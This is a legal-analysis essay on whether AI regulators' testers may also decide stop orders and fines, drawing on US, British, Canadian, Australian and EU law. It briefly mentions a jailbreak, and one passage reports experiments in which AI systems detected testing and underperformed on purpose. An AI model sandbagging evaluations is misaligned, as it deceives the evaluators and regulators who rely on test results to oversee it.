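Section 554(d) also does not apply to "applications for initial licenses". The Act defines a licence to include any agency approval or other form of permission. If Congress forbade companies to release a frontier model without an agency's approval, each approval would almost certainly be an initial licence.

The engineers who had tested the model could then meet the director privately and help write the decision, even if the statute required a formal hearing. Congress made the exception because it saw first-time licensing as closer to making policy than to accusing somebody. A developer would thus have less protection from the testers' influence under a law that bans every release until the agency agrees than under one that allows release and makes the agency bring a case. The burden of proof would normally differ too, because an applicant has to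 show that it deserves a licence, whereas an agency seeking a stop order has to prove the danger.

The exception covers only initial licences, so it would not apply to withdrawing an approval. The Act generally requires an agency to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before it revokes a licence, unless public safety demands otherwise. In a formal hearing, the testers would again have to stay out of the decision. Frequent updates would make it harder to tell what counts as an initial licence, because the developer might say that a new version of an approved model falls under the old licence, while the agency might treat it as a new application.

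The licensing exception covers only the agency's own staff. Under section 557(d) of the U.S. Code, outsiders with an interest in a formal proceeding may not privately contact the people deciding it about its merits, and an official who receives such a communication must put it on the public record. Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about the Fable 5 jailbreak in June. If a formal decision on Fable had been pending, he could not have raised the matter privately with the officials deciding it.

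### When the statute requires no formal hearing

Section 554 does not apply when a statute lets an agency issue orders without a hearing on the record, as many statutes do. If an AI law promised developers only "a hearing", judges would have to decide whether Congress meant a formal one. In recent decades appeals courts often accepted agencies' view that such wording did not require a formal hearing, partly because of the deference that *Loper Bright* ended.

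In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV* (1990), the Supreme Court held that courts may not require more procedure for informal agency decisions than the Constitution or a statute does. An AI developer would still be entitled to a brief explanation if the agency refused its request, and a court could set aside an arbitrary decision. Because a stop order deprives a company of the use of valuable property, due process would require notice and some chance to respond, though in an emergency that chance may come after the order takes effect.

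None of this would keep the testers out of the decision. Under the constitutional standard set in *Withrow*, engineers could test a model, recommend an order and help the director write it. The agency could adopt stricter rules for itself, and courts would generally hold it to them, but a later director could repeal them. If Congress wants testing and deciding to stay separate, it has to write that into the AI statute.

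### A director who has already spoken

An official who may lawfully both investigate and decide cases can still be disqualified from a particular case for commenting on it too soon or for having worked on its facts in an earlier job. Both happened to Paul Rand Dixon, who chaired the FTC in the 1960s. In *Texaco v. FTC* (1964), an appeals court found that his speech to petrol retailers showed he had partly made up his mind about a pending case. In 1966 another court disqualified him because, as counsel to a Senate subcommittee, he had already worked on much the same facts.

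In the best-known case, the FTC accused a charm school, Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools, of misleading advertising, and its hearing examiner dismissed the charges. While the staff's appeal was before the commissioners, FTC chairman Paul Rand Dixon gave a speech to newspaper people that mocked advertisements promising that a charm school could turn a reader into an airline hostess. He did not name the school. The commissioners then ruled against it. In *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools v. FTC* (1970), the federal appeals court in Washington threw out the ruling and told the commission to reconsider the case without Dixon. The judges asked whether a disinterested observer could conclude that an official had, to some extent, judged the facts of a particular case before hearing it.

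Earlier in the same dispute, in 1968, that court had allowed the FTC to issue a press release about its complaint. An agency can therefore tell the public that it has brought a case, but a problem arises if someone who will decide the case suggests how it should end.

The director of an AI agency could say on television that no company should sell a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and still decide cases, because that is a view about policy, like the cement commissioners' view of pricing. But if the director says that a named model can do this and has to be withdrawn, while a hearing on that model is pending, a court applying *Cinderella* should disqualify the director. An official evaluation report with the same finding is safer under *Pangburn*, particularly if the staff who wrote it take no part in the decision. The agency would be wise to publish test results under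 the testers' names and have the director avoid public comment on individual models.

Disqualification is easier in a commission, where the remaining members can vote. When an agency has a single director, the rule of necessity may let even a biased official decide if nobody else legally can. An AI statute could avoid this by naming a deputy to decide in the director's place. The authority of *Cinderella* is also somewhat uncertain, because the Supreme Court mentioned it in a footnote in *Withrow* and expressly left open whether cases like it were right.

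### Fines and juries

Until 2024, lawyers mostly argued about who within an agency could decide a case. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that agencies cannot decide some cases themselves at all. The SEC had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge-fund manager, and his firm of securities fraud, chosen to hear the case in-house and imposed a $300,000 penalty. The Court held, by six votes to three, that both were entitled to a jury trial under the Seventh Amendment, which preserves that right in "Suits at common law".

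Chief Justice Roberts compared the case with the lawsuits that English and American law courts traditionally heard. He considered the wrong that the SEC alleged and the remedy it wanted, giving more weight to the remedy. A fine meant to punish is a law court's remedy, and securities fraud resembles ordinary fraud. The exception for "public rights" covers matters that Congress may leave to officials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), these include revenue collection, foreign commerce, immigration, public benefits and patents, but the Court has never fully defined the exception. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor warned that the ruling cast doubt on more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose fines.

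In the Supreme Court case *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), Roberts showed how such fines could be upheld. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. The companies paid and then claimed a right to a jury. The court ruled against them by eight votes to one because they had never been obliged to pay. If a company ignores an FCC penalty order, no interest builds up, and the commission cannot use the unpaid order against it in other proceedings. The Justice Department can sue for the money within five years, but it must then prove the whole case to a jury, which gives the FCC's findings no weight. The SEC, by contrast, could have taken its penalty out of Jarkesy's wages.

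Some judges have extended *Jarkesy*. In *Intuit, Incorporated versus Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Edith Jones (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court that threw out an FTC order involving no fine. The FTC had found that Intuit misled people by advertising its tax software as free, and had restricted for twenty years how Intuit could advertise anything as free. Jones held that deceptive advertising claims are so close to old claims of fraud and deceit that only a federal court may decide them. She confined the ruling to deceptive advertising.

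Before the ruling, the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal group that supported the FTC, had argued to the court that Congress in 1914 deliberately limited such orders to future conduct so that they would not affect vested private rights. That historical point is fair, but Jones thought the early cases upholding FTC orders did not address the question that *Jarkesy* made decisive.

The Supreme Court may clarify the public-rights exception in a case it heard on 10 November 2026. The Labor Department had fined Sun Valley Orchards, a New Jersey farm, about half a million dollars over unsafe water, overcrowded housing and unpaid wages for workers on temporary visas. A lower court ruled that the department had to go to federal court. According to KJZZ's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts seemed sceptical of the government,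 while Justice Jackson suggested that the farm's lawyer was arguing against what Congress had plainly wanted. The government's lawyer, Sarah Harris, called a rule that fines must always go to court "the nuclear option". The Court had not ruled by early December.

### Which AI penalties would have to go to court

If a developer tells customers that its model passed tests it failed, that is close to fraud, and under *Jarkesy* the company is almost certainly entitled to a jury before it has to pay a fine. If someone is hurt after a developer carelessly releases a model, a fine for the release resembles a traditional negligence claim. The appeals court that first ruled for AT&T made that comparison, and the Supreme Court did not need to reject it when it reversed the ruling. An agency that tried to collect such a fine on its own authority would probably lose.

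The agency has a better chance of being allowed to decide fines itself when a company breaks a detailed technical rule, for example by reporting an incident late or by training a model above a computing threshold without telling the agency. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Court let a workplace-safety agency fine a company over an unsafe trench. Roberts later distinguished those safety rules from fraud because they resembled a building code and had no basis in the common law. He also criticised *Atlas Roofing* at length without overruling it, so relying on the case would be risky for Congress.

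Export-control fines may be safer still, because foreign commerce is on the list of public rights. That would give officials another reason to stretch export law rather than ask Congress for an AI statute. The advantage could disappear if the farm wins its case, because immigration is on the same list.

Stop orders do not trigger the right to a jury, because an order to stop is not a traditional remedy of the law courts. After *Intuit*, they may still need a judge if the wrong is one that courts have traditionally handled. An order to stop claiming that a model is safe could be challenged on that ground. An order to stop offering a model that can help make a pathogen is easier to defend, although a developer could argue that it is really a public nuisance case. A licensing law would be the most secure, since Jones herself listed decisions about government permits among the public rights.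 The choice of court could also matter. Intuit is a Californian company, but the FTC Act let it take its case to the appeals court that covers Texas, and a large AI developer could do the same under a similar statute.

Congress could use the FCC's scheme as a model for AI fines. The agency would investigate and propose an amount, and a developer that refused to pay would get a jury trial. The Congressional Research Service suggests two variations. Congress could let the company choose between the agency and a court at the start, or let the agency's own lawyers sue so that the agency does not depend on the Justice Department.

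Under the FCC scheme, the rules that keep investigators out of the decision would not apply to fines, because section 554 exempts matters that a court will later try from scratch. This does little harm to a company that insists on a jury trial, but one that pays to avoid years of litigation would be accepting a figure that the investigators may have helped to set.

### Going to court before the hearing

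For a long time, a company that thought an agency's structure was unconstitutional had to go through the agency's proceedings and raise the point on appeal. The Supreme Court changed this in 2023, in a case brought by Axon, the maker of Tasers, after the FTC challenged its purchase of a competitor. Axon went to an ordinary federal court and argued that the FTC's administrative judges were too hard to remove and, according to Reed Smith's *Unanimous Supreme Court limits FTC and other agencies' investigative power*, that the FTC wrongly combined prosecuting and judging.

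The justices held unanimously that the court could hear these claims straight away. Being subjected to an illegitimate proceeding is a "here-and-now injury", which a later appeal cannot undo. The justices did not decide whether Axon was right about the FTC, and the agency dropped its case against the company later that year.

A new AI agency should therefore expect a lawsuit as soon as it opens its first case, and perhaps sooner. The lawsuit would not stop the agency unless the developer persuaded a judge to grant an injunction, which *Withrow* makes hard if the only complaint is that the agency both investigates and decides. *Axon* covers challenges to an agency's structure, but a complaint that the director has prejudged a particular case would normally have to wait for the final order.

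### A fictional agency

Suppose Congress creates a Model Safety Agency with one director and forty technical staff, about the size CAISI seems to be. Three of its engineers test a new model, Harrier, bypass its safeguards and send the director a memo recommending a stop order. The director reads the memo, discusses it with them and signs the order.

If the statute requires a formal hearing, that sequence is unlawful. The director may read the memo when deciding whether to open a case, since *Withrow* and section 554(d) both allow that. Once the case is open, the engineers can give evidence and be cross-examined, but they cannot discuss the decision with the director. Someone else has to explain the technical evidence, and an agency with forty staff may have nobody who understands it and has not worked on Harrier. It would then need a second group of experts or experts on loan from another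 body. Even then, the memo is awkward because the director will have read the engineers' recommendation before hearing from the developer.

If the statute provides only that the director "may suspend" a dangerous model, the same meeting is probably lawful, as long as the developer had notice and a chance to answer. The meeting is also lawful if the developer was still seeking Harrier's first approval. However, the agency could not fine the developer for misleading customers about Harrier without first offering the developer a jury trial.

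In the pathogen example, the engineer who found the flaw, argued for the order and then sat on the panel has the weakest legal position. Section 554(d) would bar the engineer from the panel in a formal case. In an informal case, *Withrow* does not clearly forbid the engineer from taking part, but the board members in *Withrow* had apparently left the investigating to an employee, and *Amos Treat* weighs against allowing it.

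### The critics' case and the courts' answer

Judge James Ho, who agreed with Jones in *Intuit*, wrote separately that agencies like the FTC combine powers that the Constitution divides to protect liberty. *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016) gives critics a more precise argument. Ronald Castille approved seeking the death penalty as a district attorney, and nearly thirty years later he sat as state chief justice in the same prisoner's case. The Supreme Court held that this violated due process because one person had been both accuser and judge. Commissioners who vote to bring a case and then decide it do something similar within a year or two.

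CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* notes that lawyers have accepted one agency both investigating and deciding cases for decades, largely because of *Withrow*. The Supreme Court has not said whether *Williams* changes this. Intuit objected to the combination on due process grounds, but Jones did not need to rule on that objection.

The record gives the critics some support. In 2015 Joshua Wright, then an FTC commissioner, reviewed nearly twenty years of competition cases that had gone from the agency's own judges to the commissioners. The commissioners had found against the company every time, even when the agency's judge had cleared it. The *Intuit* case also seems to support the critics. The FTC asked a federal court in California for an early injunction, lost, and then pursued the company before its own judge and won. Agencies may choose strong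 cases, which would explain some of the wins, but that does not easily explain why the commissioners always overruled judges who had heard the witnesses and cleared the company.

Defenders answer that an independent court makes the final decision. Courts did overturn some of those FTC rulings, including ones against the drug maker Schering-Plough in 2005 and the chip designer Rambus in 2008. In both cases, the agency's judge had cleared the company and the commissioners had reversed that decision. Harris argued in the Sun Valley case that sending every penalty to court would be "catastrophic", because the government lacks the resources and would leave many violations unpunished. Expert agencies also exist partly so that people who understand a subject can make decisions about it, and a judge who has never tested an AI model is not obviously better placed to do so.

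The defenders' answer works well for fines, because under the FCC's scheme a jury considers the whole case afresh before the company has to pay. The answer is weaker for stop orders, because judges normally defer to an agency's findings of fact, and defer most on predictions at the edge of science. If the testers and director are biased in how they read an ambiguous result, a court that accepts their reading does not remove the bias.

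Court review is also slow. The Rambus case took about six years from complaint to appeal ruling, and a frontier model may be obsolete within a year. Commerce lifted its order against Anthropic after eighteen days, before any court had ruled on it. Congress could make review more useful by letting a judge examine the evidence afresh, giving the court a deadline in days, and having a stop order lapse if the agency misses its own deadline for a full hearing. Without such changes, the agency's own hearing is probably the only one that matters to the developer, which makes the case for keeping the testers out of the decision much stronger.

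## British, Canadian and Australian law on bodies with mixed functions

American courts presume that officials are honest and leave the challenger to show otherwise. British, Canadian and Australian judges start from the same maxim that no one should judge their own case, but they will quash a decision for the appearance of bias alone. A body whose testers also make its decisions is therefore more open to challenge in those countries. Legislatures in all three can relax the rule, though a human rights treaty limits how far Britain can go, and Australia's constitution reserves some decisions for judges. Canada has fewer limits, mostly from ordinary statutes.

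### The fair-minded observer

In the late 1980s Westminster City Council, led by Dame Shirley Porter, sold homes cheaply in marginal wards in the hope that the buyers would vote Conservative. The discounts cost the city £31 million, according to Oxford University Press's *Impartiality and independence*, and an auditor concluded that Porter should repay it. He had held a press conference while still investigating, which Porter argued made him look biased.

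British courts still use the test for bias that Lord Hope set in the House of Lords' *Porter v Magill* (2001), which is whether a fair-minded observer who knew the facts would see a "real possibility" of bias. No one has to prove what the official was thinking. Porter still lost. Lord Hope thought the auditor's press conference was a mistake, but the auditor had stressed that his findings were provisional, and a fair observer would have noticed that. A British AI body that announces test results before deciding what to do about them should probably say that its findings are provisional.

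The test also covers less obvious kinds of influence. In 2003 the House of Lords considered a case about barristers who sat as part-time judges alongside lay members of an employment tribunal and later appeared as advocates before those members. The Lords saw a real possibility that a lay member would unconsciously favour a barrister they had sat with, and said that the practice should end. Engineers who argued for a stop order before a panel of their own colleagues could face the same objection, even if nobody from the testing team sat on the panel.

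Parliament can override this common-law rule with clear words. An Act could allow the director of UK AISI to both supervise a test and decide what to do about the results, and the observer would have to take that into account. The European Convention on Human Rights is harder to avoid.

### What a court can put right afterwards

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people and companies the right to an independent and impartial tribunal when the state decides their civil rights or a criminal charge against them. In 1989 the European Court of Human Rights treated the withdrawal of a Swedish restaurant's liquor licence as a decision about civil rights. An order to take a commercial model off the market would surely count as one too.

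Groves (2009) points out in *The Rule Against Bias* that lawyers often confuse independence with impartiality. Impartiality is about an official's attitude to the case, while independence is about ties, such as who appoints the official and who can dismiss them. A civil servant in the Cabinet Office may be open-minded about an AI model and still fail the independence test, because a minister is in charge. Most British regulators would struggle to pass it too. The European Court of Human Rights accepts this as long as the company can then go to a court with "full jurisdiction", meaning the power to examine the relevant facts and law and to quash the decision. Most of the case law is about how much that court must be able to examine.

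John Bryan, an English farmer, built two brick buildings that his council thought looked like houses, and the council ordered him to demolish them. He appealed to a planning inspector, whom a minister had appointed and could remove from the case at any time. In *Bryan v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights agreed that the inspector was not independent, but found that an appeal to the High Court on points of law was enough to make the process fair. It reasoned that planning is a specialised subject, that the inspector had held a proper inquiry with evidence from both sides, and that Bryan no longer disputed the basic facts by the time he reached the High Court.

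British judges took the idea further in *Alconbury* (2001), which concerned ministers' power to take over planning cases and decide them under their own policies. The Lords allowed this because, in their view, a minister who answers to Parliament is the right person to decide what the public interest requires, and judges can check that the minister acted lawfully and fairly. On that reasoning, a minister could set a policy on acceptable AI risk and then issue stop orders under it.

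*Runa Begum v Tower Hamlets* (2003) was harder because it involved disputed facts. Begum refused a flat the council offered her, saying the area was dangerous. The council's own rehousing manager reviewed the case and rejected her account. The Lords again found that ordinary court review was sufficient. Lord Bingham described the factual findings as "staging posts" on the way to a broader judgement about what housing was suitable and available.

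The approach failed in *Tsfayo v United Kingdom* (2006). Tiga Tsfayo claimed housing benefit late and had to show good cause for the delay. A review board disbelieved her explanation, and its members were councillors from the authority that would have paid part of the money. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 6. The board had decided a simple question, whether she was telling the truth, which took no special expertise, and the High Court could not hear her evidence again. Landmark Chambers' *Tsfayo v United Kingdom* quotes the judges' concern that the councillors' connection with the authority might affect the findings in a way that "could not be adequately scrutinised or rectified by judicial review".

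Later cases have narrowed *Tsfayo*. Birmingham council said it had sent Fazia Ali a letter warning her what would happen if she refused a flat, but she said it never arrived. A council officer disbelieved her. In 2010 the UK Supreme Court explained that the county court judge hearing her appeal had to accept the officer's view of her credibility, but it ruled that Article 6 did not apply to this kind of housing help. In 2015 the Strasbourg judges ruled that Article 6 did apply, but found no breach. According to Irish Legal News' *No violation of article 6 after council refuses homeless woman housing*, they relied on the county court's power to carry out some review of the facts, even if it could not look at everything afresh. The dispute over Ali's letter seems much like the dispute over the excuse in *Tsfayo*, except that her case was part of a large welfare scheme and the officer who disbelieved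 her had less of a stake in the money.

### Whether a contested evaluation is like *Tsfayo*

Suppose the developer in the pathogen example challenges the stop order. Part of the dispute would be about facts, such as whether the testers used the version on sale or an earlier one. Part would be about expert judgement, such as how much more the model helps a novice than a good library does. Somebody also has to decide how much of that risk the public should bear. *Alconbury* covers the decision about risk, and *Bryan* and *Runa Begum* probably cover the expert judgement.

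Under *E v Home Secretary* (2004), a British court on judicial review may quash a decision that rests on a mistake about an existing fact, but only if the true position is uncontentious and objectively verifiable. Server logs showing that the engineers tested the wrong version would meet this requirement. But if two biologists disagreed about whether a recipe would work, the judge would normally leave the body's view in place.

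A government lawyer would say that this does not matter, because Parliament would leave the question to the testers for their expertise. That is a good answer to most challenges. *Tsfayo* was about an ordinary person's credibility, and the councillors who judged it had an interest in the money, whereas an engineer at UK AISI gains nothing if a model comes off the market.

The answer is weaker if the developer cannot check the evidence. Bryan heard the council's evidence and could answer it, but AI testers have good reason not to hand out the prompts that broke a model's safeguards, and models do not always behave the same way twice. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) mentions experiments in which AI systems detected that they were being tested and underperformed. If a developer reruns a test and gets a harmless result, the testers can say that the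 model was hiding what it can do, and they may be right. The finding then depends largely on the testers' account of how they ran the test, which starts to resemble a question of whom to believe.

So ordinary judicial review would probably be enough for a stop order if the developer first saw the test records and had a fair chance to rerun the test, and if someone outside the testing team made the decision. If the testers kept their methods secret and made the decision themselves, a court might well find a breach. Parliament could avoid the question by sending appeals to a tribunal that can hear the experts again, though that would take longer.

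A reviewing court must also be able to set a decision aside and have an impartial body take it again. In *Kingsley v The United Kingdom* (2000), the Gaming Board had already formed a view of a casino executive before it ruled him unfit for his post. English judges let the ruling stand because no other body had the power to make it, and the European Court of Human Rights found a breach for this reason. A British Act, like an American one with a single director, should therefore name a deputy to decide such cases.

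British judges could not strike down an Act that did none of this. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, they would first try to read it in a way that fits the Convention. If that proved impossible, they could declare it incompatible, and Parliament would decide whether to change it.

### When a fine counts as criminal

Fines need closer review. In *Engel v Netherlands* (1976), a case about soldiers whom the Dutch army had disciplined, the European Court of Human Rights held that whether a penalty is criminal depends on how national law classifies the offence, what kind of offence it is, and how severe the penalty could be. The national classification is only a starting point, because otherwise a government could escape Article 6 by calling its fines "administrative". Either the kind of offence or the severity of the penalty can be enough by itself to make the penalty criminal.

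The European Court of Human Rights applied these criteria in *Mereghetti v. Italy* to a fine under Italian banking rules. Italian law classed the fine as administrative, but the court treated it as criminal. The rules protected people's savings and the sound management of banks, which are general interests that criminal law usually protects, and the fine was meant to both deter and punish. A law against releasing dangerous AI models would protect public safety, so a large fine under it would almost certainly count as criminal too. A stop order normally would not, because its purpose is to prevent future harm, but it might if officials kept it in force after the developer had fixed the problem.

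The leading case on regulators is the European Court of Human Rights' *A. Menarini Diagnostics S.R.L. c. Italie* (2011). It began in 2003, when the Italian competition authority fined the drug company Menarini €6 million for fixing prices and sharing out the market in diabetes tests, as Bronckers and Vallery describe. The same authority had investigated the company. The judges held that the fine was criminal but that an administrative body could impose it before a court reviewed it. According to Berrisch (2014), they accepted this because the Italian courts had carried out a full review that went beyond the fine's legality. Those courts could examine the evidence, check the authority's technical assessments and change the amount.

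One judge, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, dissented because he doubted that the Italian courts had done this and thought they had deferred to the authority on the technical questions. His doubt would be just as reasonable about a court reviewing an AI fine, because a judge may have full legal power to re-examine an evaluation and still lack the knowledge to disagree with it. A court-appointed expert would help, if the court could find one who had not worked for either side.

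Separating staff inside the regulator does not remove the need for that court. Italy's securities regulator had separate offices to investigate cases and propose penalties, and its commissioners took the final decision. In *Grande Stevens v. Italy* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights still found that the regulator was not impartial, because all these people worked under one chairman. An appeal court had full jurisdiction and could have corrected this, but it had held no public hearing, so Italy lost.

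Some British laws already let courts review fines more closely than other orders. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a company can appeal to a court against both the decision to fine it and the amount, while an order blocking a deal is subject only to judicial review. An AI law could copy this fairly easily, whether UK AISI or the separate regulator that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants imposed the fines.

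### Canada

Canadian judges ask whether an informed person would reasonably suspect bias, which is close to the British test, but Canadian legislatures have more room to set the test aside. In *Brosseau v Alberta Securities Commission* (1989), a lawyer had worked on the prospectus of a mortgage company that later collapsed. The commission's chairman had received a police report on the company and helped to start the commission's own inquiry, and the lawyer objected when the chairman was due to hear the case. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled against the lawyer. It held that an overlap of functions authorised by statute is not in itself a ground for complaint, and that a securities commission needs some overlap to do its job.

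The court went further in *Ocean Port Hotel v British Columbia* (2001). Inspectors had imposed a two-day suspension of a hotel's liquor licence, and the hotel appealed to a board of part-time members whom the provincial cabinet could dismiss at will. The judges held that this arrangement was lawful. Tribunals like the board help carry out government policy, and the constitution does not guarantee their independence as it does the independence of courts. If a legislature says clearly how independent a body should be, the courts have to accept it.

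Combining functions can still be unlawful, as the Supreme Court of Canada found in *2747-3174 Québec Inc. v. Régie des permis d'alcool du Québec et autres* (1996). Quebec's liquor board had cancelled another bar's permits for disturbing public tranquillity. The board's lawyers could review the file, advise on whether to hold a hearing, argue the case before the directors, and then help the same directors write the decision. The judges accepted that one board could investigate and decide. They objected to the same lawyers arguing a case and helping to decide it, and to a director being able to order a hearing and then take part in it as a decision-maker. The statute did not require this arrangement, so *Brosseau* did not protect it. The court upheld the statute but left the cancellation quashed.

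The judges relied on Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms, which guarantees an independent and impartial tribunal. A national AI regulator would instead come under the Canadian Bill of Rights, a federal statute that guarantees a fair hearing. In *MacBain v Lederman* (1985), the Canadian Human Rights Commission had decided that a harassment complaint was justified and then chosen the tribunal to rule on it. The Federal Court of Appeal relied on the Bill of Rights to refuse to apply the provisions that allowed this.

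Canada nearly tested these limits for AI with a bill that died in January 2025. It would have let the industry minister, or a commissioner inside the minister's department, order a company to stop offering a high-impact AI system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. *Ocean Port* suggests that the commissioner's lack of independence would have been lawful. But the Quebec case suggests that a commissioner who let the engineers behind the complaint help write the order would have lost in court, unless the statute had plainly allowed it.

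### Australia

Australian law is more rigid because Australia's constitution, like the American one, separates judges from the rest of government, and the High Court has enforced the separation strictly. For fifty years a national industrial court both set wages and conditions and punished people who broke its orders. In 1955 it fined the boilermakers' union over a strike. The High Court ruled in the *Boilermakers'* case (1956), by four votes to three, that Parliament could not give one body both jobs. Only courts can exercise the judicial power of the Commonwealth, and those courts can do little non-judicial work. The separation applies only loosely to the states, but it would apply to a national AI regulator, which would be a federal body.

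Judicial power has no exact definition, but it is roughly the power to decide a dispute about existing rights by applying the law to past events, in a way that binds the parties. In 1992 Australia's Parliament tried to give the Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission a similar power without making it judicial. The commission could rule that someone had discriminated, and once it registered the ruling with the Federal Court, the ruling took effect as if a judge had made it. In *Brandy v Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission* (1995), a public servant whom the commission had told to apologise and pay a colleague compensation challenged the scheme. The High Court struck it down because it in effect gave the commission judicial power.

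An Australian federal regulator can still grant and cancel licences, ban people from a profession and order a company to change how it behaves in future, because those decisions create new obligations. It can also decide that a company broke the criminal law, if it must settle that question before acting on a licence. In 2012 a Sydney radio station broadcast a prank call to the London hospital that was treating the Duchess of Cambridge. The broadcasting regulator found that the station had recorded the call illegally and so broken a condition of its licence, and in 2015 the High Court held that the regulator had the power to make that finding.

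An AI regulator could therefore issue a stop order if a statute allowed it. It could not fine a developer that ignored the order, but would have to sue, and a judge would decide the case on the evidence. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who can order online platforms to remove illegal material, already works like this. In 2024 the social network X blocked a video of a stabbing in a Sydney church for Australian users but left it up for everyone else. The commissioner obtained a temporary injunction from the Federal Court, but the judge declined to extend it. A developer that switched off a model in Australia and kept it running elsewhere might get the same result.

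Parliament can also let companies appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can re-examine the facts behind an order and make a new decision. That would solve the problem in *Tsfayo* more completely than British judicial review can, though the tribunal would need members who understood the evidence.

### A dog called Izzy

Australian law on who may take part in the decision comes from a case in which a council ordered a dog to be killed. Tania Isbester lived in Knox, a suburban council area near Melbourne, and her Staffordshire terrier had injured a person's finger in an attack. Kirsten Hughes, who coordinated the council's local laws, directed the investigation, signed the charge and instructed the lawyers who prosecuted Isbester. After Isbester pleaded guilty, Hughes arranged a hearing on whether to kill the dog, gathered more evidence for it, sat on the panel of three and drafted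 the reasons. Another officer formally decided that the dog should be killed.

In *Isbester v Knox City Council* (2015), all five judges of the High Court of Australia quashed the decision. They did not find that Hughes had been unfair, and noted that she had acted diligently. But they reasoned that someone who has brought a case can be expected to want a particular outcome, even without a financial interest. They called this "incompatibility of roles". The Australian Government Solicitor's *High Court rules on apprehended bias* (2015) distinguishes it from prejudgment, which was the complaint in the American charm-school case. The judges said that once the roles are incompatible, disqualification seems the only possible outcome.

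The council argued that the prosecution was over by the time the panel met, so Hughes's interest in it had ended. The judges thought this unrealistic, since the panel used much of the same evidence. The council also argued that a colleague had made the final decision, but the judges rejected this because Hughes could have influenced him. They cited *Stollery v Greyhound Racing Control Board* (1972), in which a manager who had accused a dog owner of bribery stayed in the room while the board deliberated. The High Court overturned the board's decision even though the manager took no part in the discussion.

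The standard is looser for politicians. In a 2001 immigration case, the High Court accepted that a minister deciding in the national interest cannot be as neutral as a judge. Parliament can also authorise an overlap by statute, and Australia has its own rule of necessity.

### The Australian institute, with and without powers

Australia's AI Safety Institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It tests models, supports regulators and works with foreign institutes. It has agreements with frontier developers but no power to make them cooperate. Weatherall puts its funding at A$29.4 million over four years, against about A$460 million for its British counterpart in the 2025 spending review. A briefing to ministers, released under freedom-of-information law (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), shows that the institute began with monitoring and international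 work, and that its other work had to wait for computer systems and new staff.

On 10 November 2026, after OpenAI's breach of the health statistics website, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that frontier AI companies in Australia would have to meet "mandatory" safeguards (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026). The government plans to give the institute no powers. A new regulator would enforce the rules, and the institute would supply technical expertise, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* adds that the institute would carry out the independent assessments of models.

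There is no draft bill yet. An Office of AI in the prime minister's department is designing the legislation. The office dates from 15 July, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that the legislation should reach parliament in early 2027. The government has not yet said which companies the rules would cover or how large the "significant penalties" would be. Under *Brandy*, the regulator will have to ask a court to impose the penalties unless a company agrees to pay.

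If Parliament gave the powers to the institute instead, it could order a developer to suspend a model and sue if the developer refused. The engineer who found the flaw and pressed for action would be in Hughes's position and would have to stay out of the decision, and after *Stollery* should probably leave the room too. It is less clear whether an engineer who had only run the standard tests would have to stay out, because the judges in *Isbester* were concerned with accusers and with whoever was the "moving force" behind a case. With about A$7 million a year, the institute might struggle as much as the fictional Model Safety Agency to find an expert who had not worked on the case. The departmental secretary or the minister could sign the order, and a court would hold the minister to the looser standard.

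A separate regulator makes this easier to arrange, but the rule applies to people, whoever employs them. If the regulator's panel asked the institute's lead tester to sit in on its deliberations, a developer could still rely on *Isbester*. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the final report of the parliamentary committee on AI recommends placing evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access" to their systems. Those evaluators would be well placed to give evidence in a case but should not help to decide it.

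| | Permits | Forbids | Requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | One body testing, advising and giving orders, if an Act says so; a minister deciding under the minister's own policy | Anyone taking part whose role would suggest a real possibility of bias to a fair observer, unless an Act clearly allows it | A court that can quash the decision and have an impartial person retake it; for punitive fines, a court that can re-examine the facts and the amount |
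| **Canada** | Overlapping functions that a statute authorises; decision-makers whom the government can dismiss at will | The same staff pressing a case and then helping to decide it, unless a statute authorises it | A fair hearing; in Quebec, an independent and impartial tribunal |
| **Australia (federal)** | Orders about future conduct, licence decisions, and findings of illegality made along the way | Anyone but a court imposing a penalty; an accuser joining the decision, unless a statute allows it or nobody else can decide | A lawsuit to collect a penalty or to force a company to obey |

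## How the European Union combines evaluation and sanctions

Unlike the national institutes, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can order a frontier model off the European market and fine its developer, as well as test the model and advise governments on it. Its AI Office, which is part of the department that also promotes Europe's digital industries, does most of this work.

The office is part of the Commission, not a separate legal body. The Commission created it by its own decision in January 2024, much as British ministers created UK AISI, and under Article 3 of the AI Act any reference to the AI Office means the Commission. A company that wants to challenge the office's actions in court therefore has to sue the Commission.

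The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff days before its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A scientific panel of 60 outside experts supports it (Verdict, *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). The office also does policy work, and at a meeting in November it briefed an advisory forum on enforcement, innovation and an action plan for cyber-security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

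### From monitoring to a fine

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power over the developers of general-purpose models, so a national authority can only ask it to act. Every developer must document its models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

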